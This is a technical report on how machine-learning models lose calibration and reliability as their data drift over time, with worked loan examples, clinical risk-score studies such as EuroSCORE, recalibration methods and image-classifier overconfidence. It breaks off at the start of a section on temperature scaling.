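# Trust and explanations when a machine-learning model's data change over time

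## Drift, calibration, explanations and reliance: the basic terms

A machine-learning model is a program that learns a rule for making predictions from past examples. A bank can train one on the records of earlier borrowers, including whether each repaid, and then apply the rule to new applicants. Engineers then call the model deployed, and its rule usually stays the same until someone retrains it. Meanwhile, prices, wages, lending law and the kinds of people who apply for loans all change. *Drift* is the general term for any change over time in the data that a deployed model receives.

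A deployed model often gives a *stated confidence*, the probability it reports that its answer is correct, and sometimes an explanation of which inputs produced the answer. A user, such as a loan officer or a doctor, then decides whether to follow the answer. The confidence, the explanation and the user's habits were all formed under the old data and may not change when the data do, so accuracy can drop without any visible change on the user's screen.

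### What can change

X stands for the inputs, meaning whatever the model has on record about a case, and Y stands for the outcome. P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(Y) is how common the outcome is, and P(Y|X), "the probability of Y given X", is how likely the outcome is for a case with those inputs. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, sort drift by which of these changes. In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) doesn't. For example, different people apply for loans, but each kind of applicant is as likely to default as before. In *label shift*, P(Y) changes. Defaults become more or less common, but in the strict version, defaulters as a group have the same mix of inputs as before, and so do people who repay. In *concept drift*, P(Y|X) changes, so the same kind of applicant becomes more or less likely to default.

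Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. Of these, 800 have a long credit history and default 5% of the time, and 200 have a short one and default 20% of the time. Each group produces 40 defaults, so the overall rate is 8%. The model has learned both groups' rates correctly.

If the mix now changes to 400 customers in the first group and 600 in the second, the bank gets 20 defaults from the first and 120 from the second, or 14% overall. This is covariate shift. The model still outputs 5% and 20%, both figures are still right, and its average forecast rises to 14% without any change to the model.

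If the mix of applicants instead stays as it was and the default rate in the second group rises to 40%, there are 120 defaults (40 plus 80), or 12%, while the model's average forecast remains 8%. The applicants look the same as before, so the model produces the same scores with the same confidence and the same explanations. The error can be detected only from repayments, which come in months or years later.

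Label shift overlaps with concept drift because, by Bayes' rule, it also changes P(Y|X). Suppose a recession doubles the defaults to 160, while half the defaulters still come from each group and the people who repay keep their old proportions. The default rates are then about 10% for long histories and 35% for short ones. Label shift differs from other concept drift in that the odds of default rise by the same factor for everybody, about 2.2 here, so one correction repairs all the forecasts.

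Covariate shift can also turn into concept drift if the model lacks the relevant input. If the application form never asks about credit history, the model can do no better than predict 8% for everyone, and when the mix of credit histories changes, applicants who look identical on the form start defaulting at 14%. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) identifies such missing variables as a difficulty in tabular data, whereas research on images and text has mostly dealt with changes in P(X).

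Real cases are messier. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) examined claims from over 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The inputs changed greatly in 2020, when the pandemic reduced office visits, increased telemedicine and delayed screening. A payment rule caused concept drift. When Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, stopped covering inpatient consultations, the share of heart-failure patients who received one fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, although their heart conditions had not changed. A third change was only in record-keeping. Laboratories switched formulas for estimating kidney function and began to file the results under a new code, so a model could correctly predict poor kidney function and still count as wrong. Merging the codes solved the problem.

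Researchers use "concept drift" in different senses. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, use it for any change in the data, and report "real drift" as the usual name for a change in P(Y|X) and "virtual drift" for a change in P(X). Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, also use the broad sense. This report uses the narrow sense, a change in P(Y|X). Hinder and colleagues also classify drift of any kind by how it unfolds over time. It can happen abruptly or little by little, consist of a period in which old and new data arrive mixed together, or recur, as seasons do.

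### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model attaches 80% confidence to a batch of answers, about 80% of them should be right. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Sort the predictions into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

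$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here group *b* holds *n_b* of the *N* predictions, acc is the share of them that were right and conf is their average stated confidence. In the bank's case, suppose the model predicts "will repay" for everyone, with 95% confidence for the 800 and 80% for the 200. At the start both figures match the actual repayment rates, so the ECE is zero. It remains zero after the change of mix. After the concept drift only 60% of the second group repay, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04. The ECE is only four points because it averages a twenty-point error for the 200 people with no error for the other 800.

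Calibration alone does not make a model useful. A model that outputs 8% for every applicant is perfectly calibrated on the original data but does not help a lender choose among them. *Discrimination* is a model's ability to give higher scores to cases with the outcome than to cases without it. The common measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly picked defaulter has a higher score than a randomly picked repayer, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

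Ranking can improve while calibration gets worse, as happens in the bank's case. The model's AUC rises from 0.66 before the concept drift to 0.77 after it, because the second group, which the model ranks below the first, now contains most of the defaulters. Meanwhile, the model's probabilities have become badly wrong. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved. *Discordance between reported discrimination and translational-readiness evidence in AI-based ASCVD prediction*, a review of heart-disease models, warns of the same problem: ranking measures don't show whether the probabilities are right, yet doctors treat patients according to probability thresholds.

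The same pattern appears in real data. In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026) froze a model of severe tooth loss built on a large US health survey from 2016 and ran it on later rounds up to 2024. Its AUC fell only slightly, from 0.864 to 0.850, but its ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.035, and by the end there were only 0.79 actual cases for every case the model predicted. Severe tooth loss had become less common over that period. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model that forecasts which emergency patients will need a bed had an AUC of 0.860 on its training years and averaged 0.875 over the next six, yet its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The starting error is flattering because it was measured on the data the model had learned from, but most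 of the deterioration occurred between 2020 and 2022, so this cannot explain all of the increase.

Drift sometimes does a simple kind of damage. In a Silesian intensive-care registry covering 2010 to 2020, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death differed significantly between eras. According to *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a model built on these associations still ranked patients well by risk because the changes partly cancelled out, and its main fault was predicting too many deaths. *Recalibration*, which adjusts a model's stated probabilities without retraining it, can correct this kind of error.

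### Explanations

Two kinds of explanation matter most here. A *feature attribution* divides a model's output among its inputs, roughly by working out how far each input moves the output from a baseline. For an applicant with a short credit history, the bank's model outputs 20%, compared with an average of 8%, and the attribution assigns the extra 12 points to the short history. *Counterfactual advice* describes changes to the inputs that would have altered the decision. In this example, a longer history would have lowered the estimate to 5%, and the bank would have approved the loan.

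*Fidelity* is how well an explanation describes what the model does, regardless of how well the model describes the world. After the concept drift, the attribution of 12 points still describes the model's arithmetic exactly. But it is badly out of date as an account of credit risk, because short-history applicants now default 28 points more often than the average applicant. A user who reads the explanation as a reason to believe the forecast has no way to tell whether it still describes credit risk or only the model.

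### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (2004), a review by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, is the standard account of how people come to depend on machines. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. For a system that gives advice, trust means expecting the advice to be right. Reliance is the behaviour of following the advice. Trust, they write, "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. A loan officer may have stopped believing the scores but still follow them because overriding one means filling in a form. A record of what people did therefore doesn't show what they believed, nor does a questionnaire about their beliefs show what they did.

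*Trust calibration* is agreement between a user's trust and the system's reliability, meaning how often it is right on current cases. Lee and See, who are often credited with the idea, attribute it to Bonnie Muir (1987) and an earlier paper by Lee and Neville Moray (1994). Their own 2004 review put it at the centre of a general model. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities leads to *over-reliance*, following advice that is wrong. In their example, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Trust that falls short of the system's capabilities leads to *under-reliance*, rejecting advice that is right, as when paper-mill operators refused to use automatic controllers.

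Lee and See define two more terms relevant to drift. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large drop in reliability produces only a small drop in trust. *Temporal specificity* is how quickly trust follows changes in capability over time. A user's trust can be well calibrated on average over five years and still be dangerously miscalibrated in the month after the data change.

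Trust can also be right or wrong case by case. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 people recruited online guess from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, with a model's help. Showing the model's confidence for each record led people to trust it more where it was more confident. In a second experiment, explanations of the individual predictions had no perceivable effect on trust calibration. Better-calibrated trust did not by itself produce better decisions, since people also needed to know something the model did not. The experimenters had checked that the model's probabilities matched the outcomes. With drifted data, the same confidence display would presumably lead people to accept the model's mistakes.

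Several kinds of gap can therefore open, and they need not occur together. After the concept drift, the bank's model reports 80% confidence on answers that are right 60% of the time, a gap between stated confidence and reliability. If the loan officer still expects four correct answers in five, there is an equal gap between trust and reliability, though a colleague's warning could close it without changing the model's stated confidence. The difference between the model's estimate of 20% and the true figure of 40% is a gap between model and world. There is no gap between explanation and model in this example, but one can open when the explanation method is itself an approximation fitted to older data.

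### How common decay is

The often-repeated figure that 91% of models degrade with time comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They paired four standard regression methods with 32 data series, giving 128 pairs. The series were flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They simulated 20,000 deployments of each pair. For each deployment, they picked a random date, trained the model on the preceding year, tested it a random number of days later, and divided its squared error by its squared error at the time of training. They left out series with abrupt changes and kept only models that started out well, so neither sudden shocks nor bad models can account for the result.

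Vela and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for what counted as degradation, although they use a threshold of error below double its starting value for a separate figure on two of the series. Their examples include errors that rose gradually, errors that rose sharply after a year of good performance, and errors whose median hardly moved while the spread widened. Squared error also grows with the size of the thing predicted, so a model of a stock that has doubled in price can appear to be "aging" even when it is no worse in percentage terms. The 91% is good evidence that some deterioration is normal for forecasts of this type, but not that nine models in ten become unusable. Perhaps the more useful finding is that, on the same series, a neural network broke down after a year while a linear model stayed accurate throughout.

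Ji and colleagues used a stricter test and got a very different number. For each of 1,010 yearly prediction tasks, they trained one model on the previous year's patients and another on the current year's, tested both on current-year patients, and counted a shift only if the newer model was clearly better. They found a shift in 98 tasks (9.7%), 62 of them in 2020. They also had an algorithm search for a subgroup in which the older model did worse, then checked the result on held-back patients. They found such a subgroup in 93.0% of the tasks, so most models were still adequate for the population as a whole but out of date for some patients. The 9.7% probably understates the problem, because each comparison spans only one year and uses the AUC, which can miss a pure loss of calibration, as in the bank's case.

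Their choice of comparison also matters. Checking only whether a model does worse this year than last flagged 72 tasks, 35 of them false alarms, and missed 61 real shifts. Iovine and colleagues criticise benchmarks in general on the same grounds, because a fall in accuracy may mean either that the model is stale or that the new cases are harder for any model. In one of their standard datasets, for example, models sort American high-school yearbook portraits by sex, and the male and female portraits come to look more alike over the decades. They propose dividing the old model's accuracy by that of a model trained on the new period, so that a score of 1 means that not retraining has lost no accuracy.

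That matters for the newest results, because Holzinger and Colletti also use yearbook portraits. Convolutional networks, which analyze an image by combining small local details, scored near 93% on the period their training data covered and about 79% on later years. The simplest network lost only 7 points, but it started from a much lower score. The models that scored best at the time of training often lost the most. On sorting scientific papers by subject, though, most models lost only about 3 points over the years, whatever their design.

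How much a model's performance declines over time varies just as widely in other settings. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), the AUC of a classifier that predicts engagement with questions on an online forum fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, worse than chance, after 52 weeks. Retraining every quarter largely restored it. By contrast, *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) followed forecasts of processor and memory load on computer servers and found no gradual decline common to all 16 series, only sudden bad weeks on particular machines.

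Ordinary testing tends to hide this decay because developers often shuffle their data before setting some aside for the test, so the model trains on cases from the same months it is tested on. For seven models of flight delays, *Aeolus* (2025) reports that shuffling raised the AUC by 0.057 on average compared with testing on later flights. No one has found a dependable way to prepare a model for data that do not yet exist. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) confirmed that a news model that was never updated had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) 30% higher than one updated regularly. They then tried to prepare models for future data by averaging past versions or projecting their trend forward. Across news, academic papers, satellite images and yearbooks, no method consistently beat using the latest version.

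## Surgical and kidney risk scores that stopped matching outcomes

Hospitals used risk scores long before they had machine learning, and some scores have been in use long enough to show how a decade of drift affects the probabilities they give. EuroSCORE (the European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation) estimates a patient's chance of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Its logistic version adds up weighted risk factors, such as age, a recent heart attack and the urgency of the operation, and converts the total into a probability. The weights come from data on 19,030 patients who had heart surgery in eight European countries in autumn 1995. According to *EuroSCORE updated* (BMJ, 2012), the score became the basis for many conversations with patients about risk, benefit and consent.

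*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers compared EuroSCORE's predictions with the results of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of the period, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted that 7.6% would die, and 2.8% did. The AUC, which medical papers usually call the c-statistic, varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend.

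Predicted risk rose while deaths fell because two kinds of drift happened together. Patients became older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, so the formula produced higher risks. This was covariate shift, and on its own it would have left the predictions correct. But there was also concept drift, because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare were improving and a patient with given risk factors was less likely to die than before. The researchers suggest that these improvements made surgeons more willing to operate, which would mean they also contributed to the rise in predicted risk.

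### Why the ranking survived

As in the bank's case, the AUC can stay high because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose 900 patients each have a 4% risk of death and another 100 have a 40% risk, for an average of 7.6%. Better care then cuts every patient's odds of dying by about 70%. The true risks fall to about 1.2% and 17%, and the average falls to 2.8%. A score that still outputs 4% and 40% now predicts 2.7 deaths for every one that occurs. But it still ranks the 100 patients most likely to die at the top, and its AUC rises slightly, from 0.73 to 0.76.

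A model's ranking of patients by risk can also get worse, such as when patients become more alike or a risk factor becomes less important. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, studied 141,696 patients at the University of Kansas Medical Center and found that an old kidney-injury model fell steadily further behind models refitted on each new year's data. But the gap in AUC never exceeded 0.051, so most of what the old model had learned was still useful. Predicted probabilities are more fragile because a general improvement in care, which is common in medicine, is enough to make them inaccurate.

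### What a clinician who trusts the number gets wrong

A patient given a 20% risk of death by EuroSCORE in 2011 probably had a true risk nearer 8%, by a calculation set out below. If the surgeon believes the risk of death without the operation is 12%, the score makes surgery look more dangerous than going without it, when surgery is the safer choice. The surgeon advises against the operation, and the patient agrees because of the same wrong number. Both are over-relying on the score, even though it errs on the side of caution.

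Overestimated risk can also lead to too much treatment. In an example from Van Calster and colleagues, a doctor who suggests a biopsy whenever the predicted risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10% will perform many unnecessary biopsies if the model's predictions are too high.

Surgeons get little warning from their own experience that a risk score has stopped matching outcomes, because patients with high scores still die more often than patients with low ones. A surgeon who performed 200 operations a year on a typical mix of patients would have seen about six deaths when the score predicted about 15, and could easily have credited the difference to good surgery. Hospital managers who checked only the AUC would also have seen nothing wrong.

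The error also distorts comparisons between surgeons. A surgeon with typical patients and a death rate of 5.6%, twice the average, would still have been well below the predicted 7.6%. Keogh (2006), in *Logistic, additive or historical*, had already warned that neither version of EuroSCORE was still robust enough for comparing individual surgeons.

### Seven kidney models built on the same data

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) is a study of whether newer methods also go out of date, though for a different condition. The researchers built seven models, some with regression and some with machine learning, to predict whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, while in hospital. They built the models from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals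 and tested them on the next nine years of admissions.

The c-statistics stayed around 0.75, but all seven models predicted too many cases of kidney injury. The excess grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and fairly stable in the neural network and the random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees. Kidney injury fell from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%, although patients were older and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer. Even a model that still predicted an average of 7.7% would have ended up forecasting about five cases for every four that occurred. Davis and colleagues linked the growing overprediction to the fall in kidney injury, and the differences between model types to changes in how strongly particular risk factors were associated with injury.

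Machine learning models do not always drift less than regression models. In a related thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) also predicted death within 30 days of admission, and a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps its weights small drifted about as little as the random forest.

In heart surgery, the models ranked in a different order again. Dong, Sinha and colleagues trained five models on UK operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on operations from 2017 to early 2019 (*Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, 2024). Random forests and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, were best at ranking patients by risk. Logistic regression was the only model whose calibration did not measurably worsen, although the neural network's expected calibration error rose by only about 0.14 percentage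 points over the 27 months.

Dong and colleagues also tested EuroSCORE II, which replaced the original score in 2012, and report an ECE of about 0.36. That figure is hard to believe, because the predicted risk averaged about 3% and 2.8% of patients died, and with averages that small the ECE can't be much above 0.06. Another analysis of the same operations, *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery*, found that none of the newer models was significantly better calibrated than EuroSCORE II.

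### Evidence from hospitals now

These studies replay old records, but Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems that a large healthcare organisation was using on real patients. Over 18 to 24 months, nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds. One system predicted whether a patient would need intensive care within 24 hours. Its AUC was 0.82 before deployment, 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that. Its calibration slope fell much faster, from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71.

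The calibration slope measures whether predictions are spread out by the right amount. A slope of 1 is ideal. Below 1, the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. If there is no other error, a slope of 0.71 means that a predicted risk of 90% should be about 83%, and a predicted risk of 10% should be about 17%.

Two of the other systems showed a similar pattern. The fourth system used scans, and its ranking worsened more. Its AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.79, while its slope fell only to 0.89.

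The outcomes were about as common as before, so falling event rates can't explain much of the loss of calibration. Missing and late data were more closely associated with it than changes in the patients were. For example, laboratory results were more often still pending when the model made its prediction. A hospital can monitor such gaps immediately, whereas confirmed diagnoses for one of the systems took two to eight weeks to arrive. Still, these are correlations from a single organisation, and outsiders cannot examine the anonymised systems.

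Calibration can worsen without making decisions worse. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues trained models on earlier records from two German hospitals and tested them on records up to 2021. The AUCs were stable, as was calibration for kidney injury, but calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). At one hospital, the share of patients with a delirium alert rose from 10.8% to 15.4% in three years, while the share with delirium rose only from 2.2% to 2.6%.

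Even so, they found no significant change in net benefit, a measure that counts correct alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones. This finding is a useful but weak corrective, because few patients had delirium or sepsis, which makes real changes hard to detect, and net benefit doesn't capture what happens when staff grow tired of false alarms. The difference between conditions may also be partly due to how they were identified. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues used laboratory values for kidney injury but discharge codes for delirium and sepsis, and coding habits change.

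### The simplest recalibration

If a model still ranks patients well and its risks are too high across the board, one number can repair most of the damage. The correction works on the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because adding a constant there changes every probability, keeps it between 0 and 1 and leaves the ranking alone. To bring EuroSCORE's average from 7.6% down to 2.8%, the shift is

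$$\log\frac{0.028}{0.972}-\log\frac{0.076}{0.924}\approx -3.55+2.50=-1.05$$

Subtracting 1.05 from the log-odds multiplies the odds by 0.35. For a patient with a stated risk of 20%, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.0875, so the surgeon should have used a risk of about 8%.

This is an approximation, because shifting every patient's log-odds by the same amount does not shift the log-odds of the average risk by exactly that amount. In the example of 1,000 patients, a shift of −1.05 lowers the average risk only to 3.2%. The correct shift is about −1.20, which turns a 20% risk into 7%. With individual records, a statistician can find the exact value by refitting the model's intercept, the constant term in its formula.

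The correction also goes out of date. The same calculation for the start of the period gives a shift of only −0.33. If someone had applied that shift in 2001 and never updated it, the score would have predicted a death rate of about 5.6% by the end of the period, still twice the actual rate.

A single shift cannot repair predictions that are too extreme, because it moves high and low risks in the same direction. *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of the scores doctors use around operations, gives the example of a model that predicts nearly 100% where the observed risk is 75% and nearly 0% where it is 25%. The average may be perfectly right. The remedy is to fit a slope *b* as well as an intercept *a*:

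$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=a+b\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

A uniform shift still treats all patients with the same old score alike. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, found that some risk factors, including the urgency of the operation, had kept their weight, whereas surgery on the thoracic aorta had come to add less risk than it did in the original formula. After a uniform shift, predicted risks would still tend to be too high for aortic patients and slightly too low for others. Correcting this requires refitting the model to obtain new weights. Refitting is also appropriate when the model ranks patients by risk less accurately than before, or when a useful new input becomes available.

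### Recalibrating, refitting and updating on a schedule

Refitting can fix more kinds of error, but with little new data it can do serious harm. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021) used US records to predict death within a year of a lung transplant. The starting model was built on operations from 2007 to 2009, when 17.8% of patients died, compared with 13.2% from 2010 to 2015. The researchers updated it every quarter, each time using about 456 new patients, of whom about 60 had died.

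Recalibration re-estimated one or two parameters, while refitting re-estimated 15. Adjusting the intercept alone gave an AUC of 0.605 and a calibration slope of 0.758. Refitting gave an AUC of 0.570 and a slope of 0.021, which means its predictions were far too extreme. The refitted model had overfitted, or learned chance patterns in a small sample. Sixty deaths amount to only four per estimated parameter. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had a large rise in creatinine (a blood marker of kidney trouble), so the data from those quarters contained no information about that risk factor. With two years of data per update, refitting performed nearly as well as recalibration, but never better.

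Using a statistical test to select the kind of update each time worked only moderately well. The test selected a full refit in five of the 24 quarters, despite the small samples. The simulation's timing is also somewhat optimistic, because it updated the model on one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, whereas a hospital would have to wait a year to learn who had survived.

Recalibration requires only the old predictions and the outcomes, so hospitals can pool results without sharing full medical records, whereas refitting requires every input for every patient. Both need enough recent outcomes, although probabilities can be corrected without them under stronger assumptions. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome just to check a model properly. At a death rate of 2.8%, 100 deaths would take roughly 3,600 operations,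 which is several years' work for a single heart centre.

Retraining can also go wrong because using a model changes the data it is later trained on. If doctors act on a high-risk warning and save the patient, the data will include a high-risk patient who lived, and a retrained model may predict low risk for similar patients. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) describes a simulation with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in which a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (its ability to leave low-risk patients unflagged) after retraining. Recalibration uses the same altered outcomes, so it can go wrong in the same way.

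Zhang, Xue and colleagues took an intermediate approach by combining an adapted version of their old model with one trained on the new data. This combination outperformed refitting alone.

A schedule specifies when to update a model but not how. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, contrast EuroSCORE, which was replaced after 13 years, with QRISK, a British risk score for heart disease and stroke that its developers update every year. Occasional updates are cheap but slow to arrive. Annual updates need steady funding and staff, and a model can still drift between them.

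A new model may also be out of date from the start. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if an outcome has been changing steadily, a model fitted to five years of data is calibrated to the middle of that period. Continuous updating reduces this delay but makes the model harder to check. It can also give a patient whose health has not changed a different risk from one visit to the next.

Any reasonable updating routine seems better than none. Tanner (2024), in *Implementation of a dynamic model*, ran two updating schemes over ten years for a cystic fibrosis survival model, one proactive and one that reacted to signs of decline. Both produced better overall calibration and discrimination than leaving the model alone. Davis and colleagues argue that updates should respond to periods of rapid drift rather than follow an annual or twice-yearly schedule.

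### Reliability as a trajectory

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) describe a model's reliability in each year by its AUC and ECE, and follow the pair over time. They define volatility as the average year-to-year change, where each change is the sum of the absolute changes in AUC and ECE. They treat recalibration and retraining as separate actions, with assumed costs of 1 and 5 units.

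They tested four policies on 1.35 million loans, training the first model on loans issued before 2010 and evaluating it on each year from 2010 to 2018. The triggered policy acted only when the inputs had drifted far enough. It recalibrated the model after moderate drift if the expected calibration error was also high, and retrained it after severe drift.

| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean ECE | Volatility | Cost |
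|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration lowered the ECE almost as much as yearly retraining did, with a fifth of the resources, but it could not improve the ranking. It also made reliability fluctuate more than leaving the model unchanged did. Rahman and Tabassum fitted a very flexible correction to each year's loans and applied it to the next year's, so each correction probably carried over some of the previous year's noise. A single-number shift would presumably have fluctuated less.

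The case for the triggered policy is weaker than it looks in the table. The policy retrained once and recalibrated twice, which comes to 7 units on the stated scale, so the reported 12 seems to include 5 for initial training that the "no updates" total leaves out. More importantly, Rahman and Tabassum chose the trigger levels using results from the same nine years, and the uncertainty ranges for volatility overlap across all four policies. Volatility is also an odd thing to minimise by itself, because it counts improvement as instability and is zero for a model that is equally bad every year.

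## Image classifiers that stay confident on changed pictures

Covariate shift did no harm in the bank's case because the model's predicted default rates were already correct for both kinds of applicant. It is often more harmful for image classifiers, because fog, motion blur or a new camera can produce pictures unlike any in the training data. The correct label for a blurred photograph of a cat is still "cat", but the classifier wasn't trained on blurred cats. Its accuracy falls, and its confidence usually falls by much less.

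Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy when the data change. They trained networks on two standard collections, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), and distorted the test pictures in 16 ways, at five strengths each. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had a median expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.127 across the distorted versions, and its ECE was above 0.288 in the worst quarter of them. Networks trained on handwritten digits also gave confident answers to pictures that weren't digits.

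The problem persists in much larger models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on everyday photographs, and one was a simple untrained baseline. The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of it to label satellite and aerial scenes. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

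On clear images, the average ECE was 0.034 for the satellite encoders and 0.038 for the general ones. Under cloud at the third of five strengths, it rose to 0.40 for the satellite encoders and 0.24 for the general ones, while average accuracy across all 16 encoders fell from 84% to 34%. Almost all of the calibration error was overconfidence. Some of the accuracy loss was unavoidable because nobody can identify a scene hidden by cloud, but a calibrated classifier would have had low confidence on those images.

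An encoder's calibration on clear images barely predicted its calibration under cloud. The rank correlation between expected calibration error (ECE) on clear images and ECE under this cloud was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Swin-Tiny, an encoder trained on everyday photographs, had the highest ECE of the 16 encoders on clear images (0.064) and the lowest under cloud (0.09).

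### Why a network can be confident about an unfamiliar picture

A classifier's last layer produces one score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities always add up to 1 across the known classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between scores. With two classes, a lead of 2 for the top class gives 88% confidence, a lead of 4 gives 98% and a lead of 6 gives 99.8%. The formula does not measure how much a picture resembles the training data.

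Training tends to enlarge these leads. It usually penalizes a network by the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right label. Once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can reduce the penalty further by becoming more confident, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). In one of their training runs, this late phase made the probabilities worse but reduced the error rate on test pictures from 29% to 27%. Developers who care mostly about accuracy therefore have a reason to let training continue.

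The next step concerns what happens away from the training data. Many networks consist of ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. Suppose someone takes an input x and multiplies it by a larger and larger number t. Beyond some point, tx stays in a single region, and the lead of one class over another is

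$$z_1(tx)-z_2(tx)=g\,t+c$$

where g and c are constants. Unless g is zero, the lead grows without limit and the confidence approaches 100%. If g is 2 and c is 0, for example, tripling t from 1 to 3 raises the confidence from 88% to 99.8%, even though the input is now farther from anything in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens almost always. One remedy, from *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), is an extra class whose score outgrows the others far from the data.

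This proof does not fully explain overconfidence on photographs. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so nobody can scale up a picture's pixel values forever, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also points out. Fog and blur don't move a picture far away in this sense either.

A simpler explanation may be that the satellite encoders produce nearly the same internal numbers for a distorted picture as for a clear one, so the scores and confidence also stay nearly the same. Lehmann and colleagues found some evidence for this. On a similarity scale where 1 means that distortion left the arrangement of the internal numbers unchanged, the satellite encoders averaged about 0.82 and the general ones 0.61. The satellite encoders also made more than twice as many confident errors as the general ones on images whose internal numbers changed a lot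 (14% of test images against 6%).

This is only a correlation, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, was both stable and the least overconfident of all. The two groups also differed in design and training. For example, developers of general encoders often blur and recolour their training pictures, which may have prepared those encoders for the test.

### Temperature scaling and its frozen correction

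The standard repair is *temperature scaling*, which divides every score by the same positive number T before applying the softmax. The new confidence is

$$\hat q=\max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

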